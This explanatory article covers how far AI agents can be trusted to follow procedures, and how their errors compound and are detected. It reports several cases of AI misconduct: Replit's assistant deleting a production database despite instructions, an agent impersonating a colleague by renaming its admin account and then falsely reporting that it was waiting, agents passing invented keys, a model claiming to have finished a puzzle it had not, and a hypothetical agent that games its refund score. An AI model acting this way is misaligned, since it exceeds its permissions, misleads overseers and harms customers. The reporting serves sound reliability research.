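# How far AI agents can be trusted to carry out procedures and decisions, and how their errors are detected

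## What an AI agent runs, and what counts as an error

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as looking up a record, running code or sending a message, and using each result to choose the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and gather information. Much of that work consists of following a procedure somebody else has written, such as applying a refund policy, keeping a running total or retrying a failed call. How far people can trust an agent with such a procedure depends on how often it makes errors and on who or what detects them. Measuring either requires first defining what the agent consists of and what counts as an error.

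### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It produces only text, so engineers wrap it in an ordinary program, the harness, to turn that text into action. The harness builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model generates, keeps track of the task's state and determines when to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and either part can be at fault. Tools are functions that the harness can call for the model, such as a database query or a payment. The model retains nothing between calls, so memory is whatever the harness stores and later puts back into the input.

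*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. Each round starts from a state, which covers the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The harness writes part of that state into the model's input, parses the model's output into an action, executes the action and adds the resulting observation to the state for the next round. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first round to the last. Its trace is the record of what the agent wrote, did and observed.

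### A refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent can reach the database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations only through 13 tools, six of which change the data. A policy document in its input states what the agent may do.

Suppose an airline on the same pattern with a short refund policy. The agent must confirm that the customer's user ID matches the booking. Basic economy tickets carry no refund once 24 hours have passed since purchase. Other tickets earn the fare back, less a fee of 75 dollars per passenger, and bag charges come back in full. Before paying, the agent must state the amount and get an explicit yes. A customer now asks to cancel a trip for two, bought nine days ago in economy at 240 dollars a seat, with one bag at 40 dollars. The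 right refund is 2 × (240 − 75) + 40 = 370 dollars. A run that goes well looks like this:

1. The harness assembles the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. The model generates a question asking for the user ID and the booking reference.
2. The customer supplies both. The model generates a call to the look-up tool; the harness runs the query and adds the result to the input.
3. The user ID matches. The model generates a working note: economy, nine days old, two passengers, one bag, fee applies.
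4. It works out 370 dollars, either in its own text or with a calculator tool.
5. It tells the customer the amount and asks for a yes, which the customer gives.
6. It generates a call to the refund tool with the booking, the amount and the original card. The harness executes the call, which cancels the booking and pays the money.
7. It confirms the refund to the customer, and the harness ends the run.

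Nothing outside the conversation changes until step 6.

### Policy in code and policy in text

An engineer could write the refund tool in step 6 to accept only a booking reference, read the fare, purchase date and number of passengers from the database, and compute the refund itself. The same record would then always yield the same refund. If the tool instead accepts any amount the agent enters, the fee rule exists only as text in the model's input, and the model applies it anew in each run.

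Yao and colleagues enforced some rules in the tools and left others to the agent. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error, whatever the model's reasoning. No tool checks the free baggage allowance, which depends on membership status and cabin class, so the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter the number.

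Code can be wrong too. If a programmer deducts the fee once per booking instead of once per person, every couple that cancels will be refunded too much, but the error will be the same each time and one correction will fix all later cases. Even with a strict refund tool, the model still chooses which booking to refund and when to call the tool. A rule written as text, however, is only as reliable as the model's adherence to it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A database login without permission to delete would have blocked the command.

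### Why two runs of the same task differ

At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the routine that picks the next token, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate to a human (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so about one run in five escalates to a human, even when the customer's message is the same. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T = 2$. Each token the decoder draws becomes part of the input for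 the next one, so a different token can lead to a different tool call and a different observation, after which the two runs diverge.

A model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so in practice the decoder handles zero by taking the token with the highest score, which involves no random choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

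The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines choose the order of addition according to the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The scores therefore shift very slightly with the load. When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, the shift can change which one scores highest. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish, which many engineers blame, plays no part in ordinary generation. The same multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time.

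When the laboratory substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower, and on a smaller model 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang also lets users fix a random seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that other serving programs have begun to adopt such routines. It also cites evidence that the type and number of processors and the number format change outputs at temperature zero. Someone who rents a model through a commercial service usually controls none of these settings. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning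 Buy?* (2026) cites studies that found differences in final answers and generated code as well as in wording.

An agent's behaviour would still vary between runs even if its model were perfectly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal trace further variation to the harness, which may retrieve a different passage of the policy or time out and retry, and to the outside world, where a database row can change even if the model's random seed is fixed. Some of this variation is correct. For example, a basic economy passenger who writes 23 hours after purchase should get a different answer from one who writes after 25 hours. Differences in how an apology is worded are harmless, but if the agent refunds 370 dollars in one run and 445 in the next, at least one amount is wrong. Repeatability alone would not fix this, since the agent could pay the wrong amount every time.

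### Fault, error and failure

Wang and colleagues take three terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is the cause of a wrong state, an error is the wrong state itself, and a failure is a result that breaks the task's specification. Suppose that in step 4 the agent subtracts the fee once instead of twice and gets 480 − 75 + 40 = 445. The slip is the fault, and the figure 445 in the agent's working text is the error. A failure occurs if the airline pays out 445 dollars, which the agent can still prevent by recomputing the sum before step 6.

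The payment tool would accept 445 because it is a valid number. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways such systems fail, including this one, in which output is valid in form but violates a business rule and so triggers no alarm.

What counts as a failure depends on how much the specification contains. Wang and colleagues include four parts: the required outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and the budget it may spend. An agent that pays the correct 370 dollars without waiting for the customer to agree has achieved the outcome but violated the specification. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring would miss this violation, because it only compares the final database with the expected one and looks for required facts in the agent's replies. If the specification allows the agent to stop and hand an unclear case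 to a person, doing so is not a failure.

### Wrong plans, slips, misreadings and inventions

A wrong plan is a bad choice made on adequate information. The customer mentions an illness, and the agent decides to waive the fee, although the policy has no exception for illness. The refund will then be wrong even if the agent carries out every later step correctly.

In a wrong execution, the plan is sound but the agent departs from it, as in the slip that produced 445. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, both errors would fall under "decision", with a separate entry for whether the fault arose in deliberation or execution.

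A misread observation is an error in which a tool returns correct information but the agent works from something different. For example, a look-up shows two passengers, but the agent's working note lists one. The agent then adds 165 + 40 = 205 dollars correctly, but the total is based on the wrong passenger count.

An invented fact is one the agent states or uses without any observation to support it. For example, an agent may tell a customer that it has verified a booking when it never called the look-up tool. Wang and colleagues found agents passing made-up placeholders to tools, including a dummy access key for a map service, after which the tool reported success.

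The final text of a run may not show which of these happened. "One passenger" is a misreading if the look-up ran and an invention if it did not, and only the trace shows whether it ran. Even with the trace, faults are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues used separate instances of the language model Claude to label the kind of fault, and had to give them a decision tree after their labels diverged in a pilot. Humans have not yet checked the labels.

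Some faults lie outside the model. The specification may be defective. *Benchmark*, a Princeton web page on the original airline tasks of τ-bench, reports that 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, so an agent can do the right thing and still receive a fail. A tool may change its format or stop responding. The harness may also be at fault. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness still printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had labelled the runs earlier blamed some other agent for 21 of the 25.

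### Detecting, locating, preventing and auditing

"Catching errors" can mean any of four tasks. Wang and colleagues recount a trace that shows how much these tasks differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

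Detecting that this run failed only requires checking the end state, which has no repository and no server. Locating the step that went wrong means reading back through a log of 201 events to find where the agent chose to rename an account instead of searching the directory. Preventing the renaming would have required a check before it took effect, when nobody could know how the run would end. A rule against changing the user directory would have been enough. Auditing happens after the run and covers what else the run affected and who gave the agent an administrator's login. Here, an audit would find the renamed account, which the agent never restored.

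A control that does one of these jobs may not do the others. If the airline compares each night's payments with the fares, it will detect the 445-dollar refund after the money has gone, but it won't learn where the slip occurred. A 400-dollar cap in the payment tool would have stopped the payment, but the airline might never have found out why the agent asked for it. Detection is harder in service than in a test because τ-bench comes with the correct final database, while a working airline has no such reference. Locating and auditing errors depend heavily on what the harness saved. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the input as the model received it, the raw output, the parsed action, the tool's result and every retry and check, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

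When locating an error, "the step that went wrong" can mean two things. The first mistake is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had then. The decisive step is the one that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. Suppose the agent notes one passenger instead of two in step 3, and in step 5 the customer asks whether 205 dollars covers both travellers and the agent wrongly says yes. The first mistake is the note in step 3. A reader looking for the decisive step might well pick the reply in step 5, because correcting it would still have saved the run.

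### What "reliable" leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm. They consider all four separate from raw capability, so a highly capable agent can be unreliable and a weaker one dependable within its range. Their use of the term covers only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not attacks or whether the agent has the right values.

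Because of that last exclusion, a reliable agent is not necessarily trustworthy. Suppose the airline scores its agent by the share of refund requests that close without a payment. The agent might learn to steer every customer towards a voucher, run after run, and never mention the 370 dollars. If it also gives a 95 percent chance of closing each case without paying, and 95 percent of cases close that way, its stated confidence matches its success rate. The agent is then consistent and well calibrated by the airline's score, even though customers who wanted their money back didn't get it.

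## Carrying out a known procedure step by step

The refund in the airline example takes seven steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, with no chance to repair a mistake, would complete about 93 percent of such refunds correctly. At the same rate per step, it would complete a 200-step procedure correctly about 13 percent of the time. Researchers disagree about how well this arithmetic describes language models, and about why models fail at a procedure even when their input spells out every step.

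### How small error rates compound

The argument needs three premises. Every step succeeds with the same probability $p$. The steps are independent, so an error at one step leaves the odds at the others unchanged. Nothing corrects an error, so one wrong step means a failed run. A run of $t$ steps then succeeds only if all $t$ steps do:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t$$

To find the longest run that still succeeds with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides. This gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, and therefore

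$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses "horizon length", $H_s$, for the number of steps a model can complete with success probability $s$. If the model gets each step right independently with probability $p$, then $H_s = \ln s / \ln p$. At $p = 0.999$, the horizon is about 693 steps for 50 percent success and about 10 steps for 99 percent success.

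| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

The 50 percent horizon is always about 69 times the 99 percent horizon, because $\ln p$ cancels when one is divided by the other. Researchers often quote the 50 percent horizon, including when they measure horizons in human hours. If the premises hold, someone who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred has to divide that figure by about 69.

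The same formula can support pessimism or optimism. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar premises in a 2023 debate, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that when $p$ is close to 1, the 50 percent horizon is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single steps, which is the illusion their title refers to, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

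### A running total with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that they could measure errors in execution separately from errors in planning. The model's input contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one or more words, and it must look up their values, add them to a running total and report the new total. In one example, the model first receives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. On the next turn it receives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), and the total becomes −39.

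The study measured task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. It also measured turn accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the model updated its total correctly at that turn, even if it started from a wrong total. Turn accuracy distinguishes new mistakes from those carried forward from earlier turns.

The comparison of model sizes covered two open families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). Each model got one word per turn over 100 runs and had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.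 Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge that they could have stored.

Some of these failures were formatting errors. The models broke the rules for writing the answer in roughly a tenth of the samples, and Qwen3-8B did so more often because it tried to work out the sum inside the answer field. The models were also barred from writing out their working, a severe restriction that few people would place on an agent. But this restriction makes the result easier to interpret, since the model had the whole plan in front of it and could already do each turn.

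In a further test, models struggled most when they had to keep track of the state while doing something else. They were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly over the turns. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the values.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

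Turn accuracy fell during these runs, whereas it would have stayed level if every step had the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues considered whether this was because the input was getting longer or because the model's earlier mistakes, which stay in the input, were making new ones more likely. They called the second effect self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the previous answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows that length alone has an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct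 history, so scale had largely removed the effect of length. They still got worse as the share of wrong answers increased.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its input, and after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models had the same accuracy at turn 100 however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train thinking models, by rewarding correct results, to write out long reasoning before answering. This training may have weakened the models' tendency to produce a likely continuation of the history. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh, which may explain the result instead. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Gemma3 models still became less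 accurate as the errors in their history increased, even though the history included worked steps.

Other remedies helped less, or only in special cases. Prompting a model to recheck its previous total helped Gemma3 early on but made it reach its input limit sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything this task needs. It would not work for an agent handling a refund, which still needs the customer's first message.

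Self-conditioning contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, but it cannot explain why task accuracy falls below 50 percent within 15 turns. Task accuracy counts a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to condition on. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes the run less likely to get later steps right, which matters if someone hopes to repair the damage or salvage the rest of the work. Sinha and colleagues estimate from annotated failures on three agent benchmarks that between 20 and 48 percent resemble self-conditioning, though they concede that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

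They also measured how many words a model could sum in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written working, the very large DeepSeek-V3 failed at a handful of words, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Among the commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are now out of date, and they came from only 20 to 50 runs per model. They also depend heavily on the chosen threshold. If the formula applied, GPT-5's 2,176 steps at 80 percent accuracy would shrink to about 98 at 99 percent.

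### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, a public dispute had begun over whether failures on long tasks reflect bad reasoning or bad execution. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested thinking models on puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one and failed the attempt if any move was wrong.

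On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. At around eight disks, or 255 moves, the models' accuracy fell towards zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy hardly changed.

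Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired general problem-solving ability. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the result was commonly understood as a breakdown of reasoning over long plans. On this view, a system that had grasped the recursive pattern in the Tower of Hanoi would apply it to eight disks as it does to five. Shojaee and colleagues also found that puzzles with longer solutions were not always harder for the models. The same Claude model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong by about the fourth move of a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suspect that the river puzzle is rarer on the web, and that the models had learned familiar solutions more than a method.

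Sinha and colleagues argue that the models have the correct plan, since they follow it for many moves at first, and that they fail while carrying it out. *BeyondBench* (2025) documents an attempt that fits this description. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was solving a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It listed invalid moves for another 40 lines and wrote at line 63 that all the disks had reached the target peg.

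*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to Shojaee and colleagues, argued that models were shortening their answers to avoid excessive length, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, and that models could solve a 15-disk tower if asked for a short program that prints the moves. The language model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and Lawsen admitted to running too few trials for firm statistics. The technology news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had called the paper a joke full of errors and never a genuine rebuttal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who sided with Shojaee and colleagues, emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

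Shojaee and colleagues responded to the objections in a revised version of their paper. They dropped river puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and towers of more than 12 disks. They also showed that length limits could not explain the collapse, because the first wrong move came early. It came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. If a model had only stopped writing too soon, the moves it did list would have been correct.

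However, compounding also predicts early errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk towers, which corresponds to 99.33 percent accuracy per move. At that constant rate, the formula gives 43 percent success for seven disks, 3 percent for nine and 0.1 percent for ten. With 25 attempts per size, a 3 percent success rate could easily produce no successes. Half of all attempts would contain an error by about move 104, regardless of the tower's height. A small error rate can therefore explain both the early first errors and the steep collapse without any breakdown of reasoning at eight disks, since each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

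Another result is harder to explain with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The given algorithm starts the twelve-disk puzzle by moving the top ten disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the full ten-disk solution. With 25 attempts at each size, some of the gap could be chance, but it suggests that the puzzle's size affected the model's approach from the start.

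Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to check whether randomly sampling so many tokens caused the collapse. R1 then failed at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling was not the main cause. The failure could still come from either reasoning or execution, because the model's highest-scoring move can be wrong.

The algorithm experiment does not decide between them either. If models already had the plan and failed to execute it, supplying the plan again would change nothing. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places, and again saw no gain. But the algorithm they supplied there was a backtracking search, which listed moves to try without specifying which one was right, so the model still had to find the correct sequence.

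In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues describe the limit as one of both solution strategy and "consistent logical verification and step execution", which puts the two camps closer together than their titles suggest. They still disagree partly about whether faithfully following steps counts as reasoning. The rest of the disagreement is empirical, and concerns whether models fail only at execution or also misunderstand the procedure. This matters to anyone delegating work. If only execution fails, a model can write a program for a computer to run, a remedy the next section discusses. But if the model misunderstands the procedure, its program will be wrong too. A correct Tower of Hanoi program is weak evidence that a model understands the procedure, since standard versions were probably in the training data.

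The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, questions why language models should be judged without tools when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a mathematics teacher may ask students to solve an integral by hand even though software could do it. They also doubt that a model that can't reliably carry out sequential steps could coordinate several tools.

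### Steps that are much harder than the rest

The formula uses the same error rate for every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured each step's error rate separately. They gave models the best strategy for each puzzle and repeatedly asked for one move at a time from a correct position. The assumption of equal error rates was fairly accurate for the Tower of Hanoi, where OpenAI's o4-mini got no step wrong more than 8 percent of the time with up to 12 disks.

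In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the model was wrong more often than right on a few steps, though its error rate on most steps was near zero. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini once the puzzle had 12 checkers on each side (168 moves), and for GPT-5.2 once it had 15 (255 moves). They were largely different for each model, so the difficulty depended more on the combination of model and position than on the puzzle itself. When asked again, a model tended to repeat the same wrong move, which limits how much repeated attempts or voting can help.

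An average can hide an unreliable step. Suppose that one step in 168 succeeds 40 percent of the time and the others never fail. The average success rate per step is 99.6 percent, and the formula predicts that 55 percent of runs will succeed, but only 40 percent do. Someone who checked a random sample of ten steps would probably see no errors.

Pushkin and Abbé also found a benign counterpart to self-conditioning. When GPT-5.2 wrote eight moves at once and got the first right, it tended to stay accurate for the rest. The effect was weaker for o4-mini, whose accuracy usually declined towards the later moves.

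### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

In May 2026, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues) tested execution on a wider range of models. Each of its 55,000 examples starts with two numbers, S1 and S2. Every later line defines a new variable by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two earlier ones, for example S5 = S4 / S2. The model has to carry out the lines in order and return the last value. Procedures have 5 to 95 steps, and a separate setting controls how many lines back a step's inputs can come from.

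Across 15 models, the first answer was right 63 percent of the time for 5-step procedures and 20 percent for 95-step ones. When steps could use variables from up to seven lines back, instead of only the nearest, average accuracy fell by a further 24 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues, who separated look-up from addition, likewise found that much of the difficulty is in retrieving and updating the state.

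The average success rate falls more slowly than the formula predicts. A success rate of 63 percent over 5 steps implies about 91 percent per step, and at that rate almost no 95-step procedure would succeed. The mix of models explains at least part of the difference. Mistral-7B got under 2 percent of all examples right and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got 60 percent, and the average of such different models does not show how any one of them declines. For example, if half the models never erred and the other half always did, the average would be 50 percent at every length. Six models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, declined much more steeply than the average, losing more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures.

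Besides getting sums wrong, models sometimes failed to give a readable answer. The share of outputs with any readable answer was about 25 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 points. Checking the arithmetic in the lines an agent did write would not reveal that it had silently omitted later ones.

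These data also partly support the premise that nothing corrects an error. When a model's first answer was wrong, it almost never gave the right one later in the same output. Counting an output as correct if any of its answers was right, rather than only the first, raised accuracy by 0.03 percentage points on average. A model may still have corrected mistakes in its reasoning before giving its first answer, which this measure would miss.

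Some of the examples were harder than "simple arithmetic" implies, because repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10^190 and answers had to match to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, and the newest commercial model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at a low reasoning setting. Current commercial agents may well follow a procedure correctly for longer than the models tested here.

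### A procedure of 196 tool calls

The tests so far gave models no tools. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026) comes closer to an agent's working conditions. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. For a short text, MD5 goes through 64 rounds, each of which mixes and reorders four large numbers.

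Each operation was a tool that ran exact code, so the model did no difficult arithmetic. It had to call the tools in the right order, pass the four numbers from one call to the next and reorder them correctly after each round. A complete run took 196 calls: two to set up, three in each round and two to finish. Every call depended on earlier ones, and a single wrong digit would make the fingerprint wrong. The texts were unusual enough that the model could not have memorised their fingerprints.

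With one provider hosting the model, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints (62 percent) were correct. Pai and Xian compare this with the 14 percent success rate that the formula predicts for 196 calls at 99 percent accuracy per call, and conclude that long procedures pose no fundamental barrier. But the formula also predicts 62 percent success if accuracy is 99.75 percent per call. The result therefore does not refute the argument that errors compound, though it shows that a model can be that accurate when tools do the arithmetic.

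The 62 percent also leaves out most of the attempts. Of 105 logged sessions with that provider, 71 ended without a fingerprint, and counting them lowers the success rate to 20 percent. That is probably too low, since some of the 71 were test runs that the researchers aborted during development, but in others the model looped or stopped early. Nearly half of the 71 halted within the first 24 calls, whereas a constant error rate would have spread the failures over all 196 calls. With a second provider, the same model produced only two fingerprints in 73 sessions, and both were wrong.

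Runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls unless the harness returned the model's own earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Moving the same text into the visible part of the conversation did not help. This seems to conflict with the result for the Qwen3 thinking models, which coped with a history full of errors, perhaps because the harness had deleted their earlier reasoning. The difference may arise because the latest answer in the running-total task contains the whole state, whereas in MD5 the model also has to track which number now plays which role and which call comes next.

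Runs that got further usually went wrong because the model mishandled the state. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In seven long runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. This repeated error at one point resembles the errors at the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. When Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with more instances of the model, which voted on each result, copying the numbers still caused more trouble than the arithmetic.

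A session that ends without a fingerprint has visibly failed. But the 13 wrong fingerprints from the first provider had the same length and format as the 21 correct ones, so Pai and Xian could tell them apart only because a separate program had computed the right answer.

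## Putting the procedure in code, in small steps or to a vote

The model that computed MD5 fingerprints had exact tools for the arithmetic, but it had to call them in the right order, and more than a third of its finished fingerprints were wrong. An engineer could instead put all 64 rounds into one program and let the model call that. If a procedure can't be written as a program, the engineer can ask the model for one step per call, or ask for each step several times and take a vote. A program helps only if it is correct and receives the right inputs. Splitting the procedure into single steps helps only if the model can do every step, and voting helps only if the repeated answers rarely contain the same mistakes.

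### Running the procedure as a program

When a ticket qualifies for a refund, the amount in the airline example is

$$R = n(f - 75) + b$$

for $n$ passengers, a fare of $f$ dollars each and $b$ dollars in bag charges. A program containing this formula returns 370 dollars for the couple on every call. The slip that produced 445 dollars cannot happen, and small error rates no longer compound with the length of the procedure.

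The main evidence that models can write such programs is Lawsen's small test on the Tower of Hanoi, a textbook puzzle. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which passing calculations to an interpreter made models' numerical answers more accurate.

Models do less well with an unfamiliar specification. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Of these, 21 failed the acceptance test. The agents had no chance to fix them, though an engineer would normally let them try.

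A correct program can also receive wrong inputs, such as a misread passenger count or, if it takes the count from the database, the wrong booking.

The policy itself may be unclear. It denies refunds on basic economy tickets after 24 hours but grants full refunds of bag charges, which leaves open whether a basic economy passenger who cancels on the third day gets back the 40 dollars paid for a bag. Whoever writes the program has to choose an answer, and the program will apply it to every customer. The airline can find a wrong choice by running the program on cases its staff have already decided. The airline loses this protection if the agent writes a new program in each run, because nobody has tested the program that issues the refund.

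Some steps require interpreting language. For example, the agent must get an explicit yes before paying, and a formula cannot determine whether "I suppose that will have to do" counts as one.

### One step per call

Sinha and colleagues found that a model working through a long procedure in one conversation is more likely to make mistakes when the conversation contains its earlier ones. The harness can avoid this by starting a new call for each step. Each call receives the rules, the strategy and the current state, and returns one move and the new state. The harness passes the new state to the next call and discards everything else.

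Pushkin and Abbé compared this method of one step per call, which they call atomic decomposition, with two others on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In one, the model wrote the whole solution in a single response. In the other, it wrote as many moves as it could and then restarted from the position it had reached. Atomic decomposition generally worked best, though GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles. Restarting also keeps the input short, so the advantage of atomic decomposition seems to come mostly from isolating the steps.

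The drawback is that each call must rely on the state it receives. If one call returns a board with a checker missing, the next has no earlier board to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. On its hardest steps, o4-mini typically dropped one red checker from a long row while writing out the new board. They suggest numbering the checkers but have not tested this. The harness could also count the cells, since a correct board always has the same number, and repeat the call if the count is wrong.

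In the refund case, a call that reads the booking and passes on "one passenger" would mislead every later call in the same way. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts each step needs. That is easy for a puzzle, where the board contains all of them, but harder for a conversation with a customer.

### Voting until one answer is ahead

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined single steps with voting to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At each step, the harness kept asking the model for the next move until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other.

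Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each call independently gives the right one with probability $p$. If the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes, it has $w + k$ votes, and that sequence of votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever $w$ is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability of winning is

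$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

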